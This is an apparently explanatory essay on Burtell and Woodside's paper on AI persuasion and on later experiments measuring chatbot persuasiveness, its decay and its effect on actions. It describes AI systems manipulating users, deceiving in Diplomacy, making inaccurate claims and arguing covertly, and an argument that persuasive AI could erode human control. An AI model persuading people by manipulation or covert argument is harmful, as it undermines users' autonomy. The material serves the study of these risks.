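# Artificial Influence: Burtell and Woodside on the risks of AI persuasion

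## What the paper says and how its argument runs

AI persuasion is the process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs. These systems include chatbots that people talk to for hours, recommender systems that choose what people watch, and programs that bargain. *Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, then at Yale, is an early paper that treats all of these together. They argue that systems which change people's beliefs, whether or not anyone wants them to, could contribute to a loss of human control over the future, and that none of four possible responses, from prohibition to legal remedies, would be completely effective. Woodside's background is in machine learning safety. Before a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, he earned a computer science degree at Yale and did research at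 UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, according to CSET's staff profile, *Thomas Woodside*.

Burtell and Woodside posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in March 2023. One web version carries the header of a conference on AI, ethics and society held in Montreal that August, with a row of X's in place of the publication identifier. The conference programme, AIES (2023), lists neither the authors nor the paper, and the dates in the header are off by a day. The authors probably formatted a draft for submission and left the header on. The paper is best treated as a preprint. It makes an argument with examples and reports no experiment of its own.

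The paper's examples reflect the technology of the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month the paper appeared, and ChatGPT had been public for less than four months. Language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce humanlike text) could already hold a fluent conversation, but they made up facts, and companion chatbots had poor memories. Burtell and Woodside had noticed that ChatGPT sometimes stood by its earlier statements whether or not they were true, and did not yet know whether GPT-4 did the same.

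### A definition without intent

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system "alter[s] the beliefs" of the people using it. Persuasion between people normally involves intent, since the speaker hopes the listener will come to believe something in particular, but they leave intent out of their definition for two reasons. A system may change a user's mind about something its designers never thought of, and it is then hard to know whether to ascribe an intention to the system itself. A definition that required intent would therefore depend on an unsettled question about machine minds, whereas researchers can at least try to measure a change in belief.

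The wording covers only users' beliefs, so it is narrower than the paper. Burtell and Woodside also worry about people who read machine-written posts without ever opening a chatbot, and several of their cases concern what people do or how long they stay.

For the mechanics of persuasion they turn to the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, whose *Communication and Persuasion* (1953) identifies four factors:

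- **The communicator.** Trustworthiness, perceived intentions and affiliations all matter, as does the ability to offer incentives such as money.
- **The content.** What matters here is above all whether the message arouses emotion.
- **The audience.** Some people want to conform to a group, and people differ in their abilities and motives.
- **How long the change lasts.** A person may seem to come round and then go on behaving exactly as before.

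Unlike the others, the last of these concerns the result of persuasion rather than its causes. It matters a good deal to the paper because Burtell and Woodside think the dangerous effects come mostly through attitudes. Hovland and colleagues use "opinion" for the answer a person usually gives to a specific question, and "attitude" for the inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. Attitudes are closer to action. A chatbot that shifts someone's survey answer for an afternoon may have changed only an opinion.

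### LaMDA, Xiaoice and Cicero

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking to it, Lemoine began to suspect that the model was sentient, and then concluded that it was. A supervisor dismissed the claim and put him on leave. Lemoine went public, and Google later fired him. Burtell and Woodside lead with this case because Google did not intend LaMDA to convince anyone that it was sentient. One case is enough to show that unintended persuasion is possible. How common it is remains open, since Burtell and Woodside don't count the people who talked to LaMDA and were not persuaded, and Lemoine's own readiness to believe may explain much of why he was persuaded.

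Xiaoice is different because its makers wanted users to keep talking to it. Microsoft launched this Chinese social chatbot in May 2014, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe its design in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. They treat small talk as a series of decisions. At each turn the program takes in the state of the dialogue, picks a skill (such as casual chat or recommending a song) and a reply, and receives a reward that depends on how the user responds. The designers look for the choices that maximize the expected number of conversation turns per session, which they estimate by averaging over millions of users for one to six months. They use a long window because a bot can stretch a single conversation with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but users then stop coming back.

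The first version of Xiaoice averaged 5 turns per session, and the sixth, in July 2018, averaged 23. Digital assistants averaged between 1 and 3, and conversations between people averaged 9 in the developers' user study. Burtell and Woodside cite the 23 and the 9 correctly but make two slips. They describe the human conversations as text messages, which Zhou and colleagues do not specify. They also give Xiaoice 660 million users by 2020, but the original figure is for July 2018 and counts subscribers.

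The developers also gave the WeChat version in China the persona of an affectionate eighteen-year-old girl. In one conversation they published, a user asks whether Xiaoice is human, and it replies that the user will find out by chatting more. Some text conversations were very long, including one of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and the developers limited sessions to thirty minutes to protect users' health. Xiaoice's chief executive, Li Di, has told a news agency that users commonly suspect a real person is writing the replies.

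The Xiaoice figures do not measure persuasion, except perhaps on the question of whether Xiaoice is a person. Turns per session measures engagement, and a long conversation can leave a user's opinions unchanged. Burtell and Woodside argue that engagement creates an opportunity for persuasion, because a user who trusts a companion is open to influence from whoever controls it. That is plausible and fits what Hovland and colleagues wrote about the communicator, but the figures do not show anyone using that opportunity.

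Cicero comes closest to deliberate persuasion. Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, pair by pair, and then all submit their moves at once. No agreement is binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, set out how the system arrives at a message:

1. A planning module predicts what every other player will do, from the board and from the conversation so far.
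2. It picks Cicero's own move as the best response to those predictions.
3. For the player whom Cicero is about to address, it considers the moves that this player is likely to make, and selects the one with the highest expected value for Cicero.
4. A language model writes a message that fits this pair of moves. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the message asks Italy for support into Bulgaria.
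5. Filters throw out messages that are nonsensical, that contradict the plan, or that would give away too much of it.

The prediction in the first step rests on a compromise between self-interest and habit. The planner assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy π (a set of probabilities over possible moves) so as to maximize

U = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here u is the expected value of the policy given how everyone else plays, τ is the policy that a model of human players would predict from the board and the dialogue, and D measures how far the chosen policy is from τ. The larger λ is, the more the planner's predictions follow how people usually play rather than what would be to their advantage. Because τ depends on the dialogue, a friendly reply changes the predictions of Cicero's planner and therefore what Cicero writes next.

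Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% across 40 anonymous league games, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The researchers told the players in those games that one of them was a machine only after the research was over. Burtell and Woodside think this suggests what a similar agent might do in business or electoral politics.

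Later work has weakened the example by suggesting that Cicero wins far more by strategy than by talk. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games between Cicero and people, and asked the human players to enter their intended moves before any talking began. They counted an attempt at persuasion as a success if the recipient made a suggested move that had not been in the original plan. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for humans' attempts on each other. In a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) to a player's total, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

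However, these players knew in advance that they were playing with a machine. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of those from other people, although by the researchers' count Cicero broke its commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke theirs to each other. Some of Cicero's weakness as a persuader may therefore come from players' distrust of machines rather than from what it wrote. The result might have been different in the original games, where the machine's identity was hidden, but nobody measured persuasion in them.

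The paper covers the remaining cases more briefly. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot that then ran on GPT-3, soon shared intimate details with it, and one described it as a "wife kind of thing". Language models also repeated errors from their training data, as when GPT-3 answered a question about cold weather by calling global warming a hoax. Recommender systems may have an incentive to make users' tastes more predictable. Researchers at Berkeley had explored this effect in simulation, but Burtell and Woodside call it unclear in practice. They extrapolate from all these cases to companion chatbots that carry paid advertising and automated accounts that fake the popularity of an idea.

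### From persuasion to loss of control

The most ambitious part of the paper is a short passage on human control. Burtell and Woodside do not number their steps, but laid out in order the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems come to out-persuade nearly all humans. The authors' example is a system more persuasive than 99% of people.
2. These systems spread without regulation. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, and much less reason to prevent persuasion, or falsehoods that users are unlikely to catch.
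3. Most of society's persuasive power then sits in machines.
4. People's beliefs come to follow either the few people who run the systems or the incentives of the systems themselves. People might, for instance, come to hold beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable as consumers.
5. Whether a belief spreads comes to depend less on whether it is true, because a machine can quickly produce an elaborate story to explain away any inconsistency, even one in a person's own life.

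If all of this happened, humans would have lost some of the control over their future that they now have.

The claims about persuasive ability and regulation are empirical, and researchers can check them as systems improve and laws change. The claims about what people would come to believe and why beliefs spread are also empirical, but they are much harder to test because beliefs already spread for many reasons besides truth. The claim about where persuasive power lies is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on how one adds up the influence of a parent, a newspaper and a chatbot. The final step, from altered beliefs to lost control, is conceptual.

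The passage is also a conditional warning, not a forecast. Burtell and Woodside use "if", "could" and "might" throughout, give no probability or date, and allow that "conscious intervention" may prevent the outcome. But they state outright that AI systems already persuade people to buy products, donate to campaigns and adopt more extreme ideas.

Two of the steps need more support than Burtell and Woodside give them. The first is the 99% threshold, which only ranks a system against human persuaders. If persuasion rarely changes minds, a system could outrank almost every human and still have little effect. Burtell and Woodside give reasons why machines might persuade better than people (they never tire) and reasons why they might do worse (they have no body), but they don't settle how large the effects would be. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, cites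 the paper for the worry that people will come to trust AI companions and defer to them. It also raises the opposite possibility, that language models may add almost nothing because advertisers, campaigners and governments have been refining persuasion for so long.

The other is the inference that if machines hold most of the persuasive power, people's beliefs will follow the machines. Rival systems could push in opposite directions, as rival campaigns do now, and partly cancel out, so the argument needs the systems to agree with one another or a few of them to dominate. Burtell and Woodside give some reasons to expect a few to dominate. They think persuasive power will shift towards whoever has AI experts, money and personal data, and towards whoever faces the fewest legal barriers, so a ban on commercial tools might give states and criminals the advantage. But this supports only half of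 the fourth premise. If everyone's beliefs follow the people who run the systems, some humans are still in control, and the problem is the old one of concentrated power, exercised by new means. Humans as a whole have lost control only if beliefs follow incentives that nobody chose.

Earlier writers had made parts of this argument. In her 2021 forum post "Risks from AI persuasion", Beth Barnes argued that persuasive AI could damage collective reasoning and entrench ideologies even if no AI seeks power for itself. In "What's Wrong with Automated Influence" (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argued that the deepest problem with data-driven targeting is the illegitimate power it creates, more than any single act of manipulation. Burtell and Woodside added a definition of persuasion that doesn't require intent, examples from deployed and experimental systems, and a review of possible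 responses.

### What the definition lets in

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as an AI system altering its users' beliefs. This includes a chatbot telling a traveller that the train leaves at nine and not at ten, making a sound argument for wearing a seat belt, or telling a lie that exploits someone's grief. Because the definition covers informing, reasoning and manipulating, a warning about AI persuasion as a whole is hard to act on.

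El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, quote the definition and then distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They define rational persuasion as AI output that is likely to change what a person believes, prefers or does by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is likely to do the same by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They treat deception, which instils a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

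This lets them separate two kinds of harm. An outcome harm comes from what the person ends up doing, and even rational persuasion can cause one. For example, a system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. A process harm is damage to the person's autonomy from the method of persuasion itself, and on their account only manipulation causes it.

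The distinction matters for the argument about control. If AI systems out-persuaded nearly everyone by giving better evidence, true beliefs would have an advantage and the fifth premise would fail. So the part of the warning about truth requires manipulation, or at least persuasion without regard for truth, and neither is in the definition.

Burtell and Woodside can reply that limiting the subject to deliberate manipulation would exclude Lemoine's case and every other belief that a system instils by accident. That is a good reason to leave out intent, but not to leave out the method of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues show that it is possible to omit only intent, since their definitions refer to output "likely to convince" people, whether or not anyone meant it to, and still distinguish giving good reasons from exploiting biases.

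El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between sound argument and manipulation is hard to hold in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Companion chatbots raise the same difficulty less obviously, because rapport makes people more receptive to both sound arguments and manipulation. Burtell and Woodside could also raise the issue of control, since someone who hears only true facts and valid arguments, all selected by one company's system, may still end up believing what suits that company. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion, but a user would have trouble detecting it from inside the conversation because every statement would be accurate.

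## Whether AI persuades better than people, and why

The argument about control starts from AI systems that out-persuade nearly everyone. In *Artificial Influence* Burtell and Woodside list several reasons to expect machines to persuade better than people:

- A system can write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose among speeches from a team of writers.
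- It never tires or runs out of patience, so it can go on talking to people whom others find exhausting.
- It costs less. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may wait months between appointments, while a program can check in as often as is useful and adjust its message in light of every other patient's responses.
- It can play a role. People may trust a language model more than they should if it answers as a mental health professional.
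- It can personalize, which means fitting each message to the individual who receives it, and do so for millions of people at once.

Burtell and Woodside also list reasons to doubt that AI persuades better than people. A program has no body, so it cannot win trust through gesture or manner, and it cannot review a restaurant from experience. People often distrust new technology, especially if they have seen it fail or distrust whoever controls it. People also tend to conform to those around them, but may not feel the same pressure in a private chat with a machine.

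For a while, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found this on average, though results varied a great deal with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Two much larger projects, both involving the UK government's AI Security Institute, have since tested several of the reasons on the list.

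### Choosing among candidate replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0 to 100 scale, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these people and a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers report it in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the scale.

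They also built the kind of selection system that Burtell and Woodside had described, which Hackenburg and colleagues set out as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind, along with the person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the person's opinion would move. A model that scores replies in this way is a reward model.
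3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn (12 in one study and 20 in another).
4. The reward model scored each reply in light of everything said so far. If *h* is the conversation and y₁, …, yₖ are the candidates, it computed a predicted change R(h, yᵢ) for each one.
5. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score. Once the participant had answered, the process began again.

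Selecting among candidate replies added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to an effect of 7.3 pp for open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. It added only about 0.6 pp to an effect of 9.8 pp for models that developers such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. These models may write more uniform replies, which would leave less to choose from. The system also chose only among replies that followed the same rhetorical strategy, so a wider choice might work better. Selection still helped more than training open-weight models on about 9,000 successful conversations, which produced a gain of 0.26 pp, too small to distinguish from zero.

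### Personalization

Burtell and Woodside emphasize personalization, writing that persuasion works best when it is personal. They imagine programs replacing campaign volunteers and quickly shifting mass opinion. Their evidence is that 76% of customers are frustrated by unpersonalized recommendations, and that 78% say they are more likely to buy again from companies that personalize. Those figures measure what shoppers like, not whether personalization changes their minds.

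Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalize persuasion in the 2025 experiments. They gave some models the participant's starting score and a written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations that included this information and nine other details, such as age, gender, ideology and party. The third method gave the same information to the reward model. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

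Other researchers have found a larger effect from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and GPT-4 did best when it had personal information about its opponent. Differences in study design may explain the gap. Comparing a personalized AI with a human debater measures the effect of personal data together with any other advantage the AI has. The smaller sample also makes the estimate less precise. In addition, people reveal a good deal about themselves in free conversation, so a model can adapt its arguments without being given personal data. Such data may add more in a formal debate, where an opponent has less chance to ask questions.

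In a smaller experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, however, neither customized messages nor conversations persuaded people better than one basic argument, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. But Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the smaller experiment may have missed modest effects. On the present evidence, personalization helps a little, and Burtell and Woodside overrated it.

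### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders directly in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking with an AI or a person. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The best persuader in each human group except the random laypeople won £1,000.

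| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, chosen through a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research on issues they had picked | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

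The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Even so, no individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The researchers put the chance that a new persuader from any of these lay or debating groups would outperform the AI at less than one in a thousand, so AI has passed the 99% threshold in Burtell and Woodside's argument for typed conversations between strangers.

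Coaching did not rescue the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They went on to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same study, their deficit shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The 4.6 in the table pools AI results from several studies.)

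When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had averaged 294 words and answered in under a second.

That result counts against stamina as the explanation. The slowed AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the fast one, and for longer than the coached debaters, yet it lost its lead. The human persuaders also showed no sign of fatigue over successive conversations. Stamina could still matter in a relationship that lasts months, which these experiments did not test.

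The set-up also favoured whoever could type fastest. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be at less of a disadvantage, and so would anyone allowed to speak, since a person can say 294 words in about two minutes.

### Many claims, not all of them true

Speed and length seem to matter because they let the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

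The 2025 experiments had similar results. Instructions to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, a larger increase than storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values or any other strategy the researchers tried. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on separate election experiments, also reports that, of 27 strategies, supplying facts was among the best predictors of success.

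This does not prove that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive, because slowing it also changed its timing and the length of its messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims might raise the odds that one suits the particular listener. In that last case, making many claims would achieve much of what Burtell and Woodside expected from personalization, without personal data.

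In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when instructed to supply information and 78% otherwise. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

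When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion. Listeners also did not penalize them. In 2026, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

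These results support a weaker version of Burtell and Woodside's fear about truth, in which false claims persuade about as well as true ones rather than better. They also blur the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, because offering facts and evidence seems rational, yet hardly anyone can check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat.

### Money given and minds changed back

To see whether AI could change behaviour as well as opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each participant talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. This is the best evidence that AI is better than people at changing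 behaviour as well as survey answers, but participants had only £1 to give, and it came from the researchers. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the conversations with canvassers nor those with Claude had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Opinions also drifted back. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted 2,782 people from the opinion experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI kept a lead of only 1.5 pp. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

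A single conversation does not change people's views for long. Repetition might sustain the effect, but Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found almost no change from a chatbot that argued covertly whenever its topic came up.

### Distrust, bodies and conformity

Distrust of machines has held up worst among Burtell and Woodside's reasons to doubt that AI persuades better than people. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies,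 participants had rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless.

When to exercise is a low-stakes choice, and people may be warier when more is at stake. The Diplomacy players who knew they faced Cicero were quick to mark its messages as lies, but they were competing with it. Tomaino's effect also can't account for all of AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody told those participants whom they were talking to, though the long, instant replies must have been a strong hint to some of them.

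There is less evidence on whether having a body makes AI more persuasive. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues had AI callers phone about 4,300 US adults to argue about defence spending or aid to the poor. The callers ran on GPT-4o, and conversations of two to three minutes moved people towards the AI's side on average, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. AI can evidently persuade by voice without a body, but the experiment compared male voices with female ones, not AI with human callers, so it cannot show how much a body would add.

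Male and female voices were equally persuasive overall, but *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports that female voices were somewhat less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. If this exploratory finding holds up, synthetic voices have some of the same social disadvantages as human ones. As for faces, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, though meeting someone in person may have a different effect.

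Burtell and Woodside were uncertain whether people feel pressure to conform to an AI's views, and that is still unclear. One of the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments was to tell participants that other people agreed with the policy, and it worked less well than supplying facts. But that strategy tests pressure from other people, as reported by a machine, and not pressure to agree with the machine itself. The effect of role-play is also unknown, since neither of the large projects isolated what happens when a model poses as a professional.

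### Who gains persuasive power

The experiments support Burtell and Woodside's prediction that persuasive power will shift towards those with AI experts, but give less support to their predictions about money and personal data.

Bigger AI models are very expensive to build but only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points, on top of the 10.6 points that the leading models of the time achieved. Among models that developers had trained extensively themselves, size had no reliable relationship with persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. Skill at post-training therefore matters more than size, though a rich organization can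 hire people who have that skill.

Personal data added less than half a point. The researchers gained more from the thousands of conversations with before-and-after opinions that they used to train the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use such records to train persuasive models.

The reward model results are also the best reason to expect persuasive power to spread. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 to about 9 pp, matching the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with few resources could build strong persuaders and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That goes a little further than the experiment, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through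 OpenAI's service, so the small model still needed a large commercial one to choose its replies. Someone could presumably train an open-weight model to do the scoring, but would also have to collect the conversations to train it on.

Most campaigns would not need to go to that trouble. The AI systems that beat the debaters and canvassers in 2026 were general-purpose models given at most a page of instructions, so a small charity could use the same ones. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the suppliers would gain leverage even if every campaign had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If rival campaigns had equally persuasive AI, the advantage would go to whichever could get more people to talk to it.

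## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life

Researchers who study AI persuasion pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, therefore calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, and the total saving is only between a quarter and about half, even though a chatbot conversation costs almost nothing.

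Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". People who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their beliefs on its topic very strongly, and they trust the AI as a source by default. A control group doesn't solve this problem, because it consists of the same kind of volunteers. The comparison correctly measures the effect on people willing to have the conversation, but not on people who would have left it.

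Linch (2026) gives a more mixed assessment in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, mass persuasion and deception, and guesses that current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at it. The experiments alone would suggest a higher ranking, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world. That impression is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful covert persuasion is hard to detect.

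### The 2026 US midterm elections

An election would be a good place to see whether AI persuasion works outside experiments. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI", the candidate told CBS News. A growing number of campaigns did the same, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They gave a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, and it could hold thousands of conversations a day. Some chatbots only recorded what voters cared about, while others tried to change their minds.

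Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, says that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign responded, and that 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that means 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 conversations of an hour or more. An hour is much longer than the conversations in the experiments, so the chatbot clearly held the attention of a few people. The low reply rate may have more to do with political texts than with AI, since volunteers who text strangers may do no better.

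Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But polls miss for many reasons, and they would already have counted anyone the advertisements persuaded early. No one knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI also can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation.

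An illustrative calculation shows how much a low reply rate matters. Suppose that 1.7% of the targeted voters reply and that each of them moves by 12.9 pp, the AI's initial effect on the people whom researchers later recontacted after the experiments with debaters. The average shift across all targets is then

0.017 × 12.9 pp ≈ 0.22 pp

By the follow-up, only 1.9 pp remained. With the same decay, the campaign's average effect would fall to 0.017 × 1.9, or about 0.03 pp. Even these figures are overestimates, because they treat every reply as a full conversation. But opinions don't always drift back so far. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

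### Signatures last longer than opinions

A campaign may only need to get its supporters to act, without changing anyone's opinion. The effects of an action can last after the mood that prompted it has passed.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to get them to sign, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points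 in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue changed attitudes the most but was the least effective at getting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others was the most effective at getting them, at 23.7 percentage points. The AI's advantage in making many factual claims, which seems to explain its lead over human debaters, may therefore matter less when the aim is to get people to act.

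In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. This makes the low reply rate to campaign texts less of an obstacle, because the few people who reply to a candidate's chatbot are probably already sympathetic. If 1.7% of 100,000 voters replied and the chatbot raised signing among them by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 335 signatures, and it would keep them even if the signers later lost enthusiasm.

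Hackenburg and colleagues note that they paid people to take part and that signing a petition takes very little effort. They suggest, as sceptics do, that the main obstacle to this kind of AI persuasion may be getting people to engage at all. But their results weaken any inference that small changes in opinion will lead to only small changes in behaviour.

### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

People open everyday assistants for their own purposes, so getting them to engage is easy, but the subject on which someone wants to persuade them may not come up. Kalla tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used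 the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a two-choice question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

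This is the sceptics' best evidence, because it still uses a persuasive AI, without a captive audience. However, the average effect could be small either because covert arguments hardly work or because they work well but the topic rarely comes up. In the second case, a supplier could increase the effect by steering conversations towards the topic, though users might then notice. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because it came at the end. If the final survey followed soon after, the 0.36 effect was still fresh and would probably have faded.

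The experiment covered one economic policy and used a general chatbot. It did not test what happens when a user is emotionally attached to the system, when the system leans the same way on many topics, or when someone uses it for years. All three would apply to the companion chatbots Burtell and Woodside describe.

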